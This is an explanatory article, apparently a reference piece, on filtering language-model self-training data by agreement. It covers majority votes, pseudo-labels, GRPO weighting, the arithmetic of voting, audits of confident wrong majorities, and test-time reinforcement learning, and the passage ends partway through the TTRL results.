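# Agreement as a filter for self-training data: majority votes, second methods, generated tests and panels of graders

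## How models are trained on their own answers, and why votes are used

Self-training means training a machine-learning model on its own outputs. For large language models, those outputs are mostly worked solutions to questions in mathematics, science and programming, each made up of reasoning followed by a final answer. Models get many questions wrong, so developers filter the solutions before training on them. The obvious filter compares each final answer with an answer key. When there is no key, developers often rely on agreement instead. They keep a solution if other solutions by the same model end in the same answer, or if a second method, a set of tests or another model supports it.

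Agreement is easy to check, and solutions that agree are often correct. But two solutions can also agree because both contain the same mistake, and training on them makes the model more likely to repeat it.

### The training loop

A language model writes a solution piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from a range of likely continuations, so a second attempt at the same question reads differently and sometimes ends in a different answer. Researchers call each complete attempt a sample, or a rollout. In one round of self-training, the model writes several samples, commonly 8 to 64, for each question in a pool. A filter or a reward sorts the samples, the developer trains the model on the result, and the updated model writes the samples for the next round.

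The training step comes in two main forms. In fine-tuning on kept solutions, the developer throws away the rejected samples and trains the model to reproduce the rest word for word, as if a teacher had written them. A rejected sample has no further effect. In reinforcement learning every sample counts. Each one earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not, and training makes the better-rewarded samples more probable and the others less so. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of the field, set out the calculation for a widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The weight on sample i is

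weight = (reward of sample i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If five of eight samples match the reference answer, the average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so the five matching samples each get a weight of about +0.77 and the other three about −1.29. If all eight match, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The formula is the same whether the reference answer came from an exam board or from a vote among the eight samples. If the vote was wrong, any correct sample in the group gets a negative weight.

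NVIDIA's winning entry to a 2025 mathematics competition for AI systems used this loop on a large scale. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team collected solutions that mix written reasoning with Python code. A first model wrote 1.2 million solutions, most of them poor, and 15,000 passed the filters. The team fine-tuned a stronger model on those 15,000, had it write 700,000 more, and kept 260,000. A third model, trained on that set, wrote more in the last round, which brought the collection to 1.7 million. Checking whether the code did anything useful helped in the first round but made results worse in the second, so the team dropped that filter. Because the team changed models between rounds, this is not strictly self-training, but the cycle of generating, filtering and training is the same.

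### Why the answer key is often missing

Reinforcement learning of this kind developed around mathematics and code because a program can check the outcome. Yang and colleagues give several reasons why this approach does not extend to all other tasks. Many tasks have more than one good answer. Human checking gets more expensive as the reasoning gets longer, and on expert-level tasks the human checkers may need a model's help to find errors.

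Many mathematics problems lack answer keys too. Moshkov and colleagues took 540,000 problems from the discussion boards of Art of Problem Solving, a site for competition mathematics. A model could extract a final answer from the discussion for 190,000 of them, but not for another 90,000. The remaining 260,000 were originally proof problems. The team had a model rewrite them as questions with a definite answer, but nobody had supplied answers to the rewritten questions.

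Existing answer keys can also be wrong, and a reward based on a wrong key penalizes the model for a correct answer. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a science and mathematics model, reports that a first inspection of its question set found incorrect and inconsistent answers.

Developers have several substitutes. The most common is a vote over samples, in which the model answers a question many times and the most frequent final answer becomes a pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as correct although nobody has checked it. Developers can also add a second method and keep only what passes both. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) rejects a machine-written question if its answer changes when the question is reworded. For code, a model can write tests and a computer can run them. The developers of *Olmo 3* (2025) kept a programming problem if its solution passed more than 80% of its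 tests, and deleted the tests it failed. Other models can also check the data. For *Teach Me After You Learn It* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 separately reviewed each multiple-choice science question, and the researchers removed a question when the two disagreed. Developers can also use graders, which are models that read a solution and judge it. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA used a grader to pick the best of five answers to each of several hundred thousand questions about company accounts.

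All of these use some form of agreement in place of a known correct answer. *DE-Venus* (2026), a framework for training with few labelled questions, supports voting but warns that samples from one model can share an error and agree on the same wrong answer, which the vote then reinforces.

### Self-consistency and the first training on votes

Voting began as a way to get better answers from a model that had already been trained. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, published in 2022 by Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google, applied it to chain of thought, the practice of having a model write out its steps before it answers. Until then, the usual procedure was to generate one solution by choosing the most likely word at each point. The Google team instead sampled many solutions and took the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. This raised accuracy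 by as much as 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The team reasoned that a hard problem usually has several correct routes to its one right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. How often mistakes differ in this way is an empirical question, and the methods described below depend on it.

Later the same year, Jiaxin Huang and colleagues used majority votes to select training data in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. They had PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, write 32 solutions to each training question, and found the majority answer without looking at the answer key. They then fine-tuned the model on the solutions that ended in that answer. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. The filter checked only the final answer, so solutions that reached the majority answer through bad reasoning also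 went into the training set. Test-time reinforcement learning, which followed in 2025, uses the majority answer as a reward.

### What developers keep and what they throw away

By 2025, votes were a routine part of preparing training data. Many published pipelines use distillation, in which one model generates the answers that are voted on and a different model learns from the result. Distillation carries the same risk of a wrong majority as training a model on its own answers.

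Moshkov and colleagues labeled 65% of their problems by vote. They had two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, write up to 32 solutions per problem. Where they had no extracted answer, they treated the most common answer as correct, however small its share. This applied to the 90,000 problems without an answer and the 260,000 rewritten proofs. They then deleted every solution that did not reach the expected answer, which cut the number of solutions from 5.2 million to 3.2 million.

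In a successor dataset, the majority answer from a model can replace an answer written by a person. For *Nemotron-Math*, Du, Toshniwal and colleagues (2025) added questions from two mathematics question-and-answer sites, Math Stack Exchange and MathOverflow, and had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b write 16 careful solutions to each problem. If the forum had no answer, the majority answer became the label. If it had one, they kept it when at least one of the 16 solutions agreed with it and otherwise replaced it with the majority answer. The team checked some replacements by hand and judged that the forum answers were typically noisy or incomplete and the majority answers more reliable.

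The rule favours the human answer, so it can keep a wrong one. Suppose the forum answer is a mistake that the model makes in 5% of its samples. The chance that at least one of 16 samples contains that mistake is 56%. If one does, the wrong answer stays as the label, and the team then deletes the correct solutions because they don't match it. *Aryabhata 2* has the same weakness. Its developers accepted about 80% of their questions at the first attempt, tried the rest with four samples and then with sixteen, and accepted a question if any one sample matched the key.

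Mistral, the French AI company, dropped mathematics problems when a model's most common answer contradicted the answer key. *Magistral* (2025), its report on two reasoning models, describes starting with 699,000 problems. Removing proofs, multi-part problems and others that a program cannot check left 501,000. An older model then attempted each problem 16 times, and Mistral set aside those it never solved or solved too easily. Mistral trained a new model on the remaining problems by reinforcement learning, then used it to regrade the whole original set with 16 new samples per problem. This time Mistral also removed problems where most samples agreed on an answer that contradicted the key, reasoning that the key was probably wrong. This left 38,000 problems, about 5% of the original number. For programming problems, when no solution passed a test but the solutions agreed well enough, Mistral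 kept the test and changed its expected output to the most common one.

Dropping a disputed question loses some good data, since the answer key is sometimes right and the model wrong. Rewriting the key keeps the question but risks a false label. With hundreds of thousands of problems to choose from, dropping looks safer. Meituan, a Chinese technology company, also dropped questions with inconsistent or possibly wrong keys, using a voting step described in *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025).

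Other developers use votes for narrower jobs. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes using majority votes over several answers to measure how consistently a model answers a candidate question. The company's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) uses a strong model's most frequent answer as a proxy for the correct answer, then estimates a question's difficulty from how often weaker models match it. If the proxy is wrong, the question will look difficult, because weaker models that answer correctly count as failing. In *Nemotron 3 Super*, NVIDIA had a model answer each question about very long documents eight times, grouped the answers by meaning, and kept only the shortest solution from the largest group.

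Labels of this kind are also reused in other training sets. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its June 2026 model, lists the second version of the Nemotron-Math dataset as one of two main sources of its mathematics problems, with new solutions from DeepSeek's models.

Selecting difficult questions makes majority votes less decisive. Developers want questions that the model solves only some of the time, since it learns nothing from questions it always solves. Du and colleagues removed every problem that their model solved more than 80% of the time on low effort, which cut the competition problems from 175,000 to 85,000 and the question-and-answer problems from 651,000 to 262,000. *On-Policy Self-Training* discards a question when every sample gives the expected answer. Both filters remove the questions on which a vote would have been most decisive. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026)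 reports results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with eight attempts at each of 29,434 problems. The most common answer appeared in fewer than half of the attempts on 9% of all the problems, and on 28% of the 9,218 problems where the model was unsure, meaning that the most common answer appeared in at most six attempts. Part of that increase follows from how the researchers chose the unsure problems, but developers who select for difficulty choose problems in the same way.

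### The arithmetic of voting

The basic result dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet asked when a jury is more reliable than a single juror. Suppose an odd number of jurors choose between two verdicts, each juror is right with the same probability p, and they err independently, so one juror's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. If p is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single juror, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the jury grows. If p is below one half, that chance approaches 0.

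With five voters and p = 0.6, the majority is right when three, four or five of them are. Those cases have probabilities of 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.68. The same sum for other sizes gives:

| Votes | Majority right, if p = 0.6 | Majority right, if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Adding votes makes the model's most likely answer win more often, whether that answer is right or wrong. At p = 0.4, a vote of five is wrong 68% of the time and a vote of 25 is wrong 85% of the time.

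Samples from one model are independent random draws once the model and the question are fixed, but they all have the same probability p of being correct. If a question misleads the model four times in five, p is 0.2 for every sample, and 25 matching answers measure one tendency of the model 25 times.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, for an average accuracy of 76%. A majority vote over 25 samples will be right on about 80% of the questions, because it is almost always right on the first group and almost never on the second. Someone who knew only the average and treated the samples as independent jurors would expect more than 99%. Votes from different models help only to the extent that the models fail on different questions.

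Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the correct answer can win a vote with less than half of the samples if the wrong answers are scattered enough. If the correct answer appears in 30% of samples and seven wrong answers appear in 10% each, a vote of 64 samples picks the right one more than 95% of the time. If one wrong answer instead appears in 35% of samples, and the remaining 35% are scattered over many others, the same vote picks the right answer only about 31% of the time, barely better than a single sample. With 1,000 samples, that falls to about 2.5%. The model's accuracy on a single sample is 30% in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often its wrong answers coincide.

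*Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) supplies a general bound. If the right answer has probability p and some wrong answer has a higher probability q, the chance that a vote of N samples picks the right one is below

exp(−N × (√q − √p)²).

The bound is loose (in the example of 30% against 35%, it gives 15% at 1,000 samples), but it shows that the right answer's chance of winning shrinks exponentially with the number of votes. This can easily happen on multiple-choice questions with one tempting wrong option. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports in its subtitle that majority voting hurts small models on most hard science problems.

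Counting votes also requires deciding which answers are the same. A program that treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers splits the votes for the correct one, so some of a model's apparent disagreement with itself is a matter of formatting. *Which Answers Agree* (2026) checked three sets of mathematics samples and found correct answers split across several categories on 123 of 500 questions in one set, 6 of 500 in another and 12 of 716 in the third. A seemingly minor rule, reading only the model's last boxed answer, shifted the result for one set by 17.6 percentage points in votes among nine answers.

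### Two kinds of vote error

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) describes two ways a majority vote can go wrong. The first is that the population majority, the answer a model would give most often if it could be sampled without limit, is itself wrong. More samples cannot fix this error, but they can fix the second, in which the population majority is right and a limited number of samples happened to miss it.

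Their formula is exact under simple assumptions: two possible answers, independent samples, and an odd number m of them, so that there are no ties. For a given question, let B be 1 if the population majority is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V be the chance that a vote of m samples differs from the population majority. The chance U that the vote is wrong is then

U = (1 − B) × V + B × (1 − V).

When the population majority is right, the vote errs only by missing it, and U equals V. When the population majority is wrong, the vote is correct only by luck, and U equals 1 − V. The sampling part shrinks quickly. With p the chance that a single sample is right,

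V ≤ exp(−2m × (p − 1/2)²).

For p = 0.4 and 25 samples, B is 1 and V is 0.15, so U is 0.85, as shown in the table. More samples push V towards 0 and U towards 1, so the extra computing makes the wrong label more certain on a question of this kind.

The researchers extend this to a whole set of questions. If α is the share of questions on which the population majority is wrong, and p is at least γ away from one half on every question, then the average error rate of the labels differs from α by at most exp(−2mγ²). With γ = 0.3, 32 samples reduce this bound to 0.3 percentage points. With γ = 0.1, it takes about 230 samples to reduce it below one point, though the bound is conservative and fewer would usually be enough. Even with unlimited samples, the error rate would only fall to α.

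In an experiment with a small mathematics model that compared votes of 16, 32 and 64 samples, larger votes gave steadier labels, as the formula predicts. How much steadier a larger vote can make the label depends on the question. On 83 competition problems with 32 samples each, Wang and colleagues found votes ranging from nearly unanimous to badly split.

The assumption of two answers is a real restriction, but the division holds without it. With many answers, the most frequent one is still either right or wrong, and its margin over the runner-up replaces the distance from one half. Where the population majority is wrong, the exact formula becomes a lower bound, since a vote that does not select one wrong answer may select another. The independence assumption is harmless for samples from a single fixed model. Training changes the model, and therefore p, so the analysis applies to one update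 at a time.

In practice, B cannot be measured from the samples. They show which answer leads and by how much, but a large majority for a wrong answer looks the same as one for a right answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that the error in the population majority cannot, in general, be identified without an outside source of truth, and they design their training method to address only the part of the error that comes from sampling.

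### The benchmarks

Experiments on voting often use the same four sets of questions. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. Researchers use the 30 problems from a given year, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The AMC, or American Mathematics Competitions, are the easier contests that lead up to AIME, and the usual set has 83 problems. MATH-500 has 500 problems selected from a larger collection of competition mathematics. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

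Papers report results as pass@1, the average share of single samples that are correct, or as maj@n, the accuracy of the majority vote over n samples. The two can differ widely. On the 2024 AIME, Mistral Medium 3 had a pass@1 of 26.8% and a maj@64 of 43.4%. After the reinforcement learning with answer keys described in *Magistral*, the figures were 73.6% and 90.0%.

Pass@1 and majority-vote accuracy can also move in opposite directions. Mistral trained a smaller model by fine-tuning it on solutions from the larger one, and reached a pass@1 of 65.4% and a maj@64 of 90.0%. Adding reinforcement learning raised pass@1 to 70.7% and lowered maj@64 to 83.3%. This is weak evidence, because the drop amounts to two questions in a set of 30, and maj@64 on the 2025 AIME was 76.7% both before and after reinforcement learning. AIME has also become easy for current systems. Du and colleagues report a maj@16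 of 100% on both years' problems for an eight-billion-parameter model that could run Python.

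## How often repeated agreement by one model is right

The samples alone cannot show whether a model's most frequent answer is right, but the size of the majority may help predict it. Many systems use it this way, accepting an answer when, say, 80% of the samples agree and setting the question aside otherwise. How well this works depends on how many wrong answers also reach 80%, which researchers can measure on questions with known answers.

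### An audit with 265,000 samples

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured this with a graduate computer science class. Each of the 53 participants took some questions from GPQA Diamond and some from a set of 196 AIME problems, and ran one of three comparisons on OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models. Some compared the smallest model, gpt-4.1-nano, with the mid-sized gpt-4.1-mini. Others compared gpt-4.1-mini with the full gpt-4.1. The rest compared gpt-4.1-mini answering directly with the same model writing out its reasoning first. They drew 50 samples per question under each condition, for a total of 5,300 sets of 50. On average, 2.5 participants covered the same question under the same condition, so Ding could check whether an error recurred when someone else asked the question.

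For each set of 50 samples, Ding computed the vote share, C, and a majority-correct indicator, M. C is the fraction of samples that give the most frequent answer. M is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 41 of the 50 samples choose option B and the right answer is D, C is 0.82 and M is 0.

Ding used a rank correlation to measure how reliably a high vote share, C, goes with M being 1. The correlation is 0 when the two are unrelated and approaches 1 as the relationship strengthens. It was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. The lowest value was for gpt-4.1 on GPQA, the combination with the highest average vote share (0.89).

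On GPQA, gpt-4.1 reached a vote share of 0.8 or more in 77% of the sets, and 48% of those majorities were wrong (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). Its answers agreed with each other more often than those of the smaller gpt-4.1-mini, but its majority answer was right 48% of the time, against 52% for gpt-4.1-mini on the same questions.

### What a high-agreement filter keeps

Applied to a batch of 1,000 questions like those in GPQA, a rule that keeps only answers with a vote share of at least 0.8 would give roughly these results at Ding's rates:

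| Model | Right before filtering | Kept | Kept and right | Kept and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 400 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 520 | 620 | 397 | 223 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, reasoning written out | 580 | 590 | 425 | 165 |
| gpt-4.1 | 480 | 770 | 400 | 370 |

With gpt-4.1, the filter removes 230 questions, 150 with wrong answers and 80 with right ones. This raises accuracy only from 48% to 52%, while discarding almost a quarter of the data. With gpt-4.1-mini, the same filter raises accuracy from 52% to 64%. It keeps about as many right answers as with gpt-4.1 but far fewer wrong ones, so a developer who chose gpt-4.1 to label data because it is more self-consistent would get worse labels.

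Repeating the exercise would not expose many of these errors. Ding counts a model as confidently wrong when the vote share is at least 0.8 but no more than 30% of the samples are right. By this definition, gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked on 28% of the GPQA questions, and for at least one participant on half of them. A few questions may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, which would make the model look worse than it is.

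Vote share is still useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation on the stored samples, Ding stopped as soon as a consensus formed, which cut the average number of samples from 50 to about 20 without changing the majority's error rate. Vote share also predicted correctness at least as well as two other signals did. On 50 GPQA questions, gpt-4.1-mini's vote share had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, against 0.21 for the model's own confidence rating and 0.19 for the probability it gave to its answer being true. With so few questions, these differences could be chance.

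### Four options or a thousand answers

Samples agree by chance more often on GPQA than on AIME because GPQA questions have fewer possible wrong answers. Two samples that choose at random among the three wrong options of a GPQA question will match one time in three, while two random wrong answers on AIME will match about one time in a thousand. A model that guessed blindly on GPQA would still give its leading option about a third of 50 votes. In Ding's data, gpt-4.1's average vote share was 0.89 on GPQA and 0.46 on AIME, and vote share predicted correctness better on AIME under all six conditions.

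Whether a vote picks the right answer can depend on how much the wrong answers differ from one another. In an example from *Which Answers Agree*, eight of a pool of 20 samples are right. A vote among nine samples drawn from that pool is correct 20.5% of the time if the wrong samples all agree and 97.8% of the time if they all differ.

When a model answers the same question twice and is wrong both times, the two answers match far more often than random wrong answers would. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how often this happens. For the open model Qwen3-8B, answering without extended reasoning, two wrong answers matched 14% of the time on AIME and 65% on GPQA, which has four options per question. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with ten options per question, they matched 60% of the time, although random choice among the nine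 wrong options would give 11%. The rate was only slightly lower with ten options than with four, presumably because the model rarely chooses most of the added options.

A re-analysis of Ding's data supports that explanation. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used other runs of the same question to estimate which wrong answers the model tends to give, then simulated independent votes with those tendencies. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement behind wrong majorities on GPQA, so one wrong option per question that the model favors is enough to account for most of it. On AIME, the simulation reproduced only 59% to 78%. The rest may come from differences between runs, since each participant wrote their own prompt and different prompts could lead the model to different mistakes.

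A small number of options also limits how well any confidence measure can work, because some right answers are lucky guesses. Althoubi derives a ceiling for a model with accuracy a on questions where a random guess succeeds with probability c. If the model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, the share of questions it knows is

K = (a − c) / (1 − c).

Score a confidence measure by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so that 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. A perfect measure would put every known answer above every wrong one, but it could not tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Its score therefore cannot exceed

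K/a + (1 − K) × c / (2a).

Google's Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of GPQA questions correctly. By this formula, 18% of its answers came from knowledge, and more than half of its correct answers were luck. Vote share scored 0.605, against a ceiling of 0.735. At the same accuracy, the ceiling would be about 0.91 with ten options and above 0.99 with a thousand possible answers.

Another weakness of multiple choice is that a model may favour a letter regardless of what it stands for. Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions, 12 for each correct letter, by drawing 50 samples with the options in their original order and 50 more under each of two random orders. The majority accuracy of gpt-4.1-mini fell from 50% to 29%, and that of gpt-4.1 from 46% to 39%. The majority answer had the same content across all orders on only 35% of the questions for gpt-4.1-mini and 56% for gpt-4.1. Both models chose D about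 15% of the time, whichever option it labelled, while an even split would be 25%.

Some of the agreement on GPQA is therefore agreement on an answer's position. It is hard to tell how much from 48 questions, and the confidence intervals for gpt-4.1-mini's two accuracies overlap. A tendency to choose D less often can't explain the fall in accuracy by itself, because D was also the right answer to a quarter of the questions in the original order.

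### How far the audit can be trusted

The participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, so their runs are not fully independent. Nobody recorded which version of each model answered, or when. Ding therefore repeated the comparison of gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-4.1 on 48 GPQA questions, using the versions dated April 14, 2025, one fixed prompt and 20 samples per question. The vote share reached 0.8 on 81% of the questions for gpt-4.1 and 63% for gpt-4.1-mini, but the majority answer was right on 48% of the questions for both. This confirms that gpt-4.1 agreed with itself more without being more accurate. The re-run was too small to confirm that vote share was a worse guide to correctness for gpt-4.1, because the correlations were 0.35 for gpt-4.1 and 0.41 for gpt-4.1-mini, a gap well within chance.

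A larger limitation is that the models are old. The gpt-4.1 family is well behind the systems of late 2026, and the audit's main data include no model trained to reason at length before answering. Ding ran a smaller check on three Claude models from Anthropic, with ten samples for each of 48 questions. Claude Opus 4.7, the largest, reached a vote share of 0.8 on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers, and its vote share correlated with correctness at 0.74, higher than any correlation in the main study.

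These figures are uncertain because Ding could not control the sampling settings and may not have tested Opus 4.7 at its full ability. Opus's majority accuracy of 58% is suspiciously low, since Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open model, averaged 69% per sample in Althoubi's tests on the full GPQA Diamond set with reasoning switched on.

### When 64 votes do worse than one sample

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* compares a vote of 64 samples with a single sample on each question, for two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The study was pre-registered, meaning that its author fixed the predictions and pass marks before looking at the test data. The author based the predictions on 47 GPQA Diamond questions and tested them on the other 151. One prediction was that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of the questions. It did so on 60.3% of the test questions for Qwen and 65.6% for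 Llama. Over all 198 questions, the figures were 56.6% and 65.7%.

Average accuracy nevertheless rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. A few large gains can outweigh many modest losses. If the right answer appears in 20% of samples and one wrong option in 60%, a vote over 64 samples is almost never right, so voting lowers accuracy by about 20 points. If the right answer appears in 60% of samples, voting raises accuracy by about 40 points. In the study, the largest loss was 47 points and the largest gain was 70.

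The headline rate is less surprising given how weak these models are on this test. The right answer loses the vote on most questions, and whenever it loses after appearing in some of the samples, voting does worse than a single draw would on average. For training, the more useful figure is the share of questions on which the 64-vote label was wrong, which was 63% for Qwen and 69% for Llama.

The study then tried to predict when to trust a vote. One rule drew eight samples, accepted their majority if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise voted with all 64. It came within 0.2 points of plain voting for both models while using about a third fewer samples. The small difference was partly built into the rule, because when six of eight samples agree, the larger vote will usually pick the same answer, so few labels change.

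Discarding the low-agreement questions would have helped Qwen but not Llama. Qwen's majority answer was right on 52.5% of the 59 questions with a vote share of at least 0.75, compared with 27.7% of those between 0.5 and 0.75. Llama's was right on 28.6% of the 35 questions with a vote share of at least 0.75, slightly less than in the group with its lowest vote shares and hardly better than guessing.

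The second rule also did not improve on plain voting. It accepted the majority answer from four samples if the average token entropy over the whole solution was low. Token entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next pieces of text, so it is low when the model is nearly certain what to write next. A typical solution was 602 pieces long and only one of them was the answer, so the average mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

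Measuring the model's certainty when it gives its answer did not solve the problem. Even samples that disagreed with the majority typically gave their answer at odds of hundreds of millions to one over the next option. The text before the answer seems to have already determined which letter the model would write. Right answers came with slightly more certainty than wrong ones across questions, but the study found no such difference between samples for the same question, which is where a filter has to choose.

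### Reasoning models and stronger models

The pre-registered study also included an attempt to test three reasoning models through a paid service, but the service did not offer one of them, and proper runs of the other two would have cost too much. Althoubi ran open models directly. Qwen3 can answer with or without extended reasoning using the same weights (the learned numbers that define a model), so the two conditions differ only in the use of extended reasoning. Althoubi drew eight samples per question on five benchmarks and found two opposing effects.

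With reasoning on, wrong answers matched each other more often in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the chance that two wrong samples match rose from 65% to 77% on GPQA and from 14% to 26% on AIME. But the share of questions on which most samples were wrong fell from 47% to 34% on GPQA and from 80% to 17% on AIME. A reasoning model's vote is therefore wrong less often, but when it is wrong, the samples are more likely to agree.

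Vote share predicted correctness well on easier questions. On MATH-500, a right answer had a higher vote share than a wrong one 92% to 96% of the time for the Qwen3 models, with or without reasoning. On GPQA, the figure ranged from 61% to 80% across all eight models in the study. Althoubi also tried weighting the votes by various measures of confidence, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark significantly beat a plain majority vote.

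The best results for agreement come from a test on which strong models make few errors. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) sampled five answers from each model to each of 1,037 five-option questions from the American law school admission test. Six large reasoning models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of the questions, and their majority answers were right 95% to 99% of the time. GPT-5's majority answer was wrong on about ten questions, so at most about 1% of its unanimous answers were wrong. Shuffling the options changed the large models' accuracy by no more than 0.3 points, which suggests that the position effects in Ding's audit are not a general feature of language models. The remaining errors usually appeared in all five samples. Some of the questions may have been in the training data, but accuracy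 was similar on a newer test that none of the models could have seen.

Finance questions fall between the LSAT and GPQA. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 questions, most of them from professional exams. Their consistency score is related to vote share but not the same, because they mainly compared answers to altered versions of each question, with reworded text, reordered options or added irrelevant details. In a batch of 1,000 answers, 87 would be wrong. Keeping only answers that score at least 0.8 would remove 35 wrong answers and 68 right ones. Of the 897 left, 52 would be wrong, so the error rate would fall by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%.

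The paper stresses that 60% of all errors pass the filter. That is not far from the 71% implied by Ding's figures for gpt-4.1, yet 94% of the kept answers are right in one case and 52% in the other. Most of the difference comes from how many errors there were before filtering. The finance study also reports that a stricter threshold barely helps, but its scoring formula makes this almost inevitable. On a multiple-choice question, the score compares four answers, and one differing answer lowers it to 0.59, so any score above 0.8 already means that all four agree.

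On open-ended questions that asked for a figure calculated from financial tables, 83% of the errors were in the high-consistency group, compared with 48% to 60% on the three exams. The errors were less scattered than on AIME, where answers are also open-ended, possibly because there are only a few natural ways to misread a table, each leading to one particular number.

*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, also found that errors tend to repeat. It poses each question with two different sets of documents. GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely to get the second version wrong when it had got the first wrong as when it had got the first right. For a Gemini model the ratio was 10.7. The paper attributes most errors to stable false beliefs. However, differences in difficulty between questions would also raise the ratio, and a model's two wrong answers may not be the same.

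These differences matter for training because developers favour difficult questions. A model that is 99% accurate on the LSAT has little left to learn from it, and a high vote share is less reliable on the questions that are still useful. The harm from a wrong majority also depends on the training method. Fine-tuning on the kept solutions teaches the model to repeat a unanimous error, while under GRPO the model learns nothing from a unanimous group.

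## Test-time reinforcement learning: training on the majority answer

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model with GRPO, using majority votes as the only source of reward. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *TTRL* and, unusually, trained on the test questions themselves. For the 2024 AIME, they trained a model on the 30 problems without the answers, then measured how many of those problems it could solve.

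### The algorithm

For each question, one training step runs as follows:

1. The model writes 64 solutions.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each.
3. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label, however small its share.
4. Each solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not.
5. The model trains on 32 of the 64 solutions with GRPO.

The GRPO update makes solutions that match the pseudo-label more probable and the others less probable. Training on only half of the 64 solutions reduces computation, while the vote still uses all of them.

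Each time a question comes up again, the updated model writes 64 new solutions and a new vote sets the pseudo-label. This is the main difference from the 2022 experiment with PaLM, in which Huang and colleagues took one vote per question and fine-tuned on the result. Zuo and colleagues went through MATH-500 10 times, the AMC problems 30 times and the AIME problems 80 times, since small, hard sets need more repetition.

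### Results

The table gives pass@1 in percent before and after training. The researchers trained a fresh copy of each model on each benchmark.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
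| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

In the best-known result, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME, or about eight more problems out of 30. On GPQA the same model fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Random guessing would score 25% there, so its votes reflected little knowledge. The other five models gained between 1.2 and 4.9 points on GPQA, much less than in mathematics.

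Zuo and colleagues also tried the method on models from Mistral and DeepSeek. Mistral-Nemo gained ten points on MATH-500 but fell from 0.8% to 0% on AIME. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already gone through expensive reasoning training, rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME.

### Better than the starting vote

Training raised pass@1 above the starting maj@n, which would have been the limit if the model had only learned to give its original majority answer every time. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average single-sample accuracy was higher than the untrained model's 64-sample vote accuracy on every benchmark in the comparison. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the AMC problems, the final average was more than 20 points above the starting 16-sample vote accuracy.

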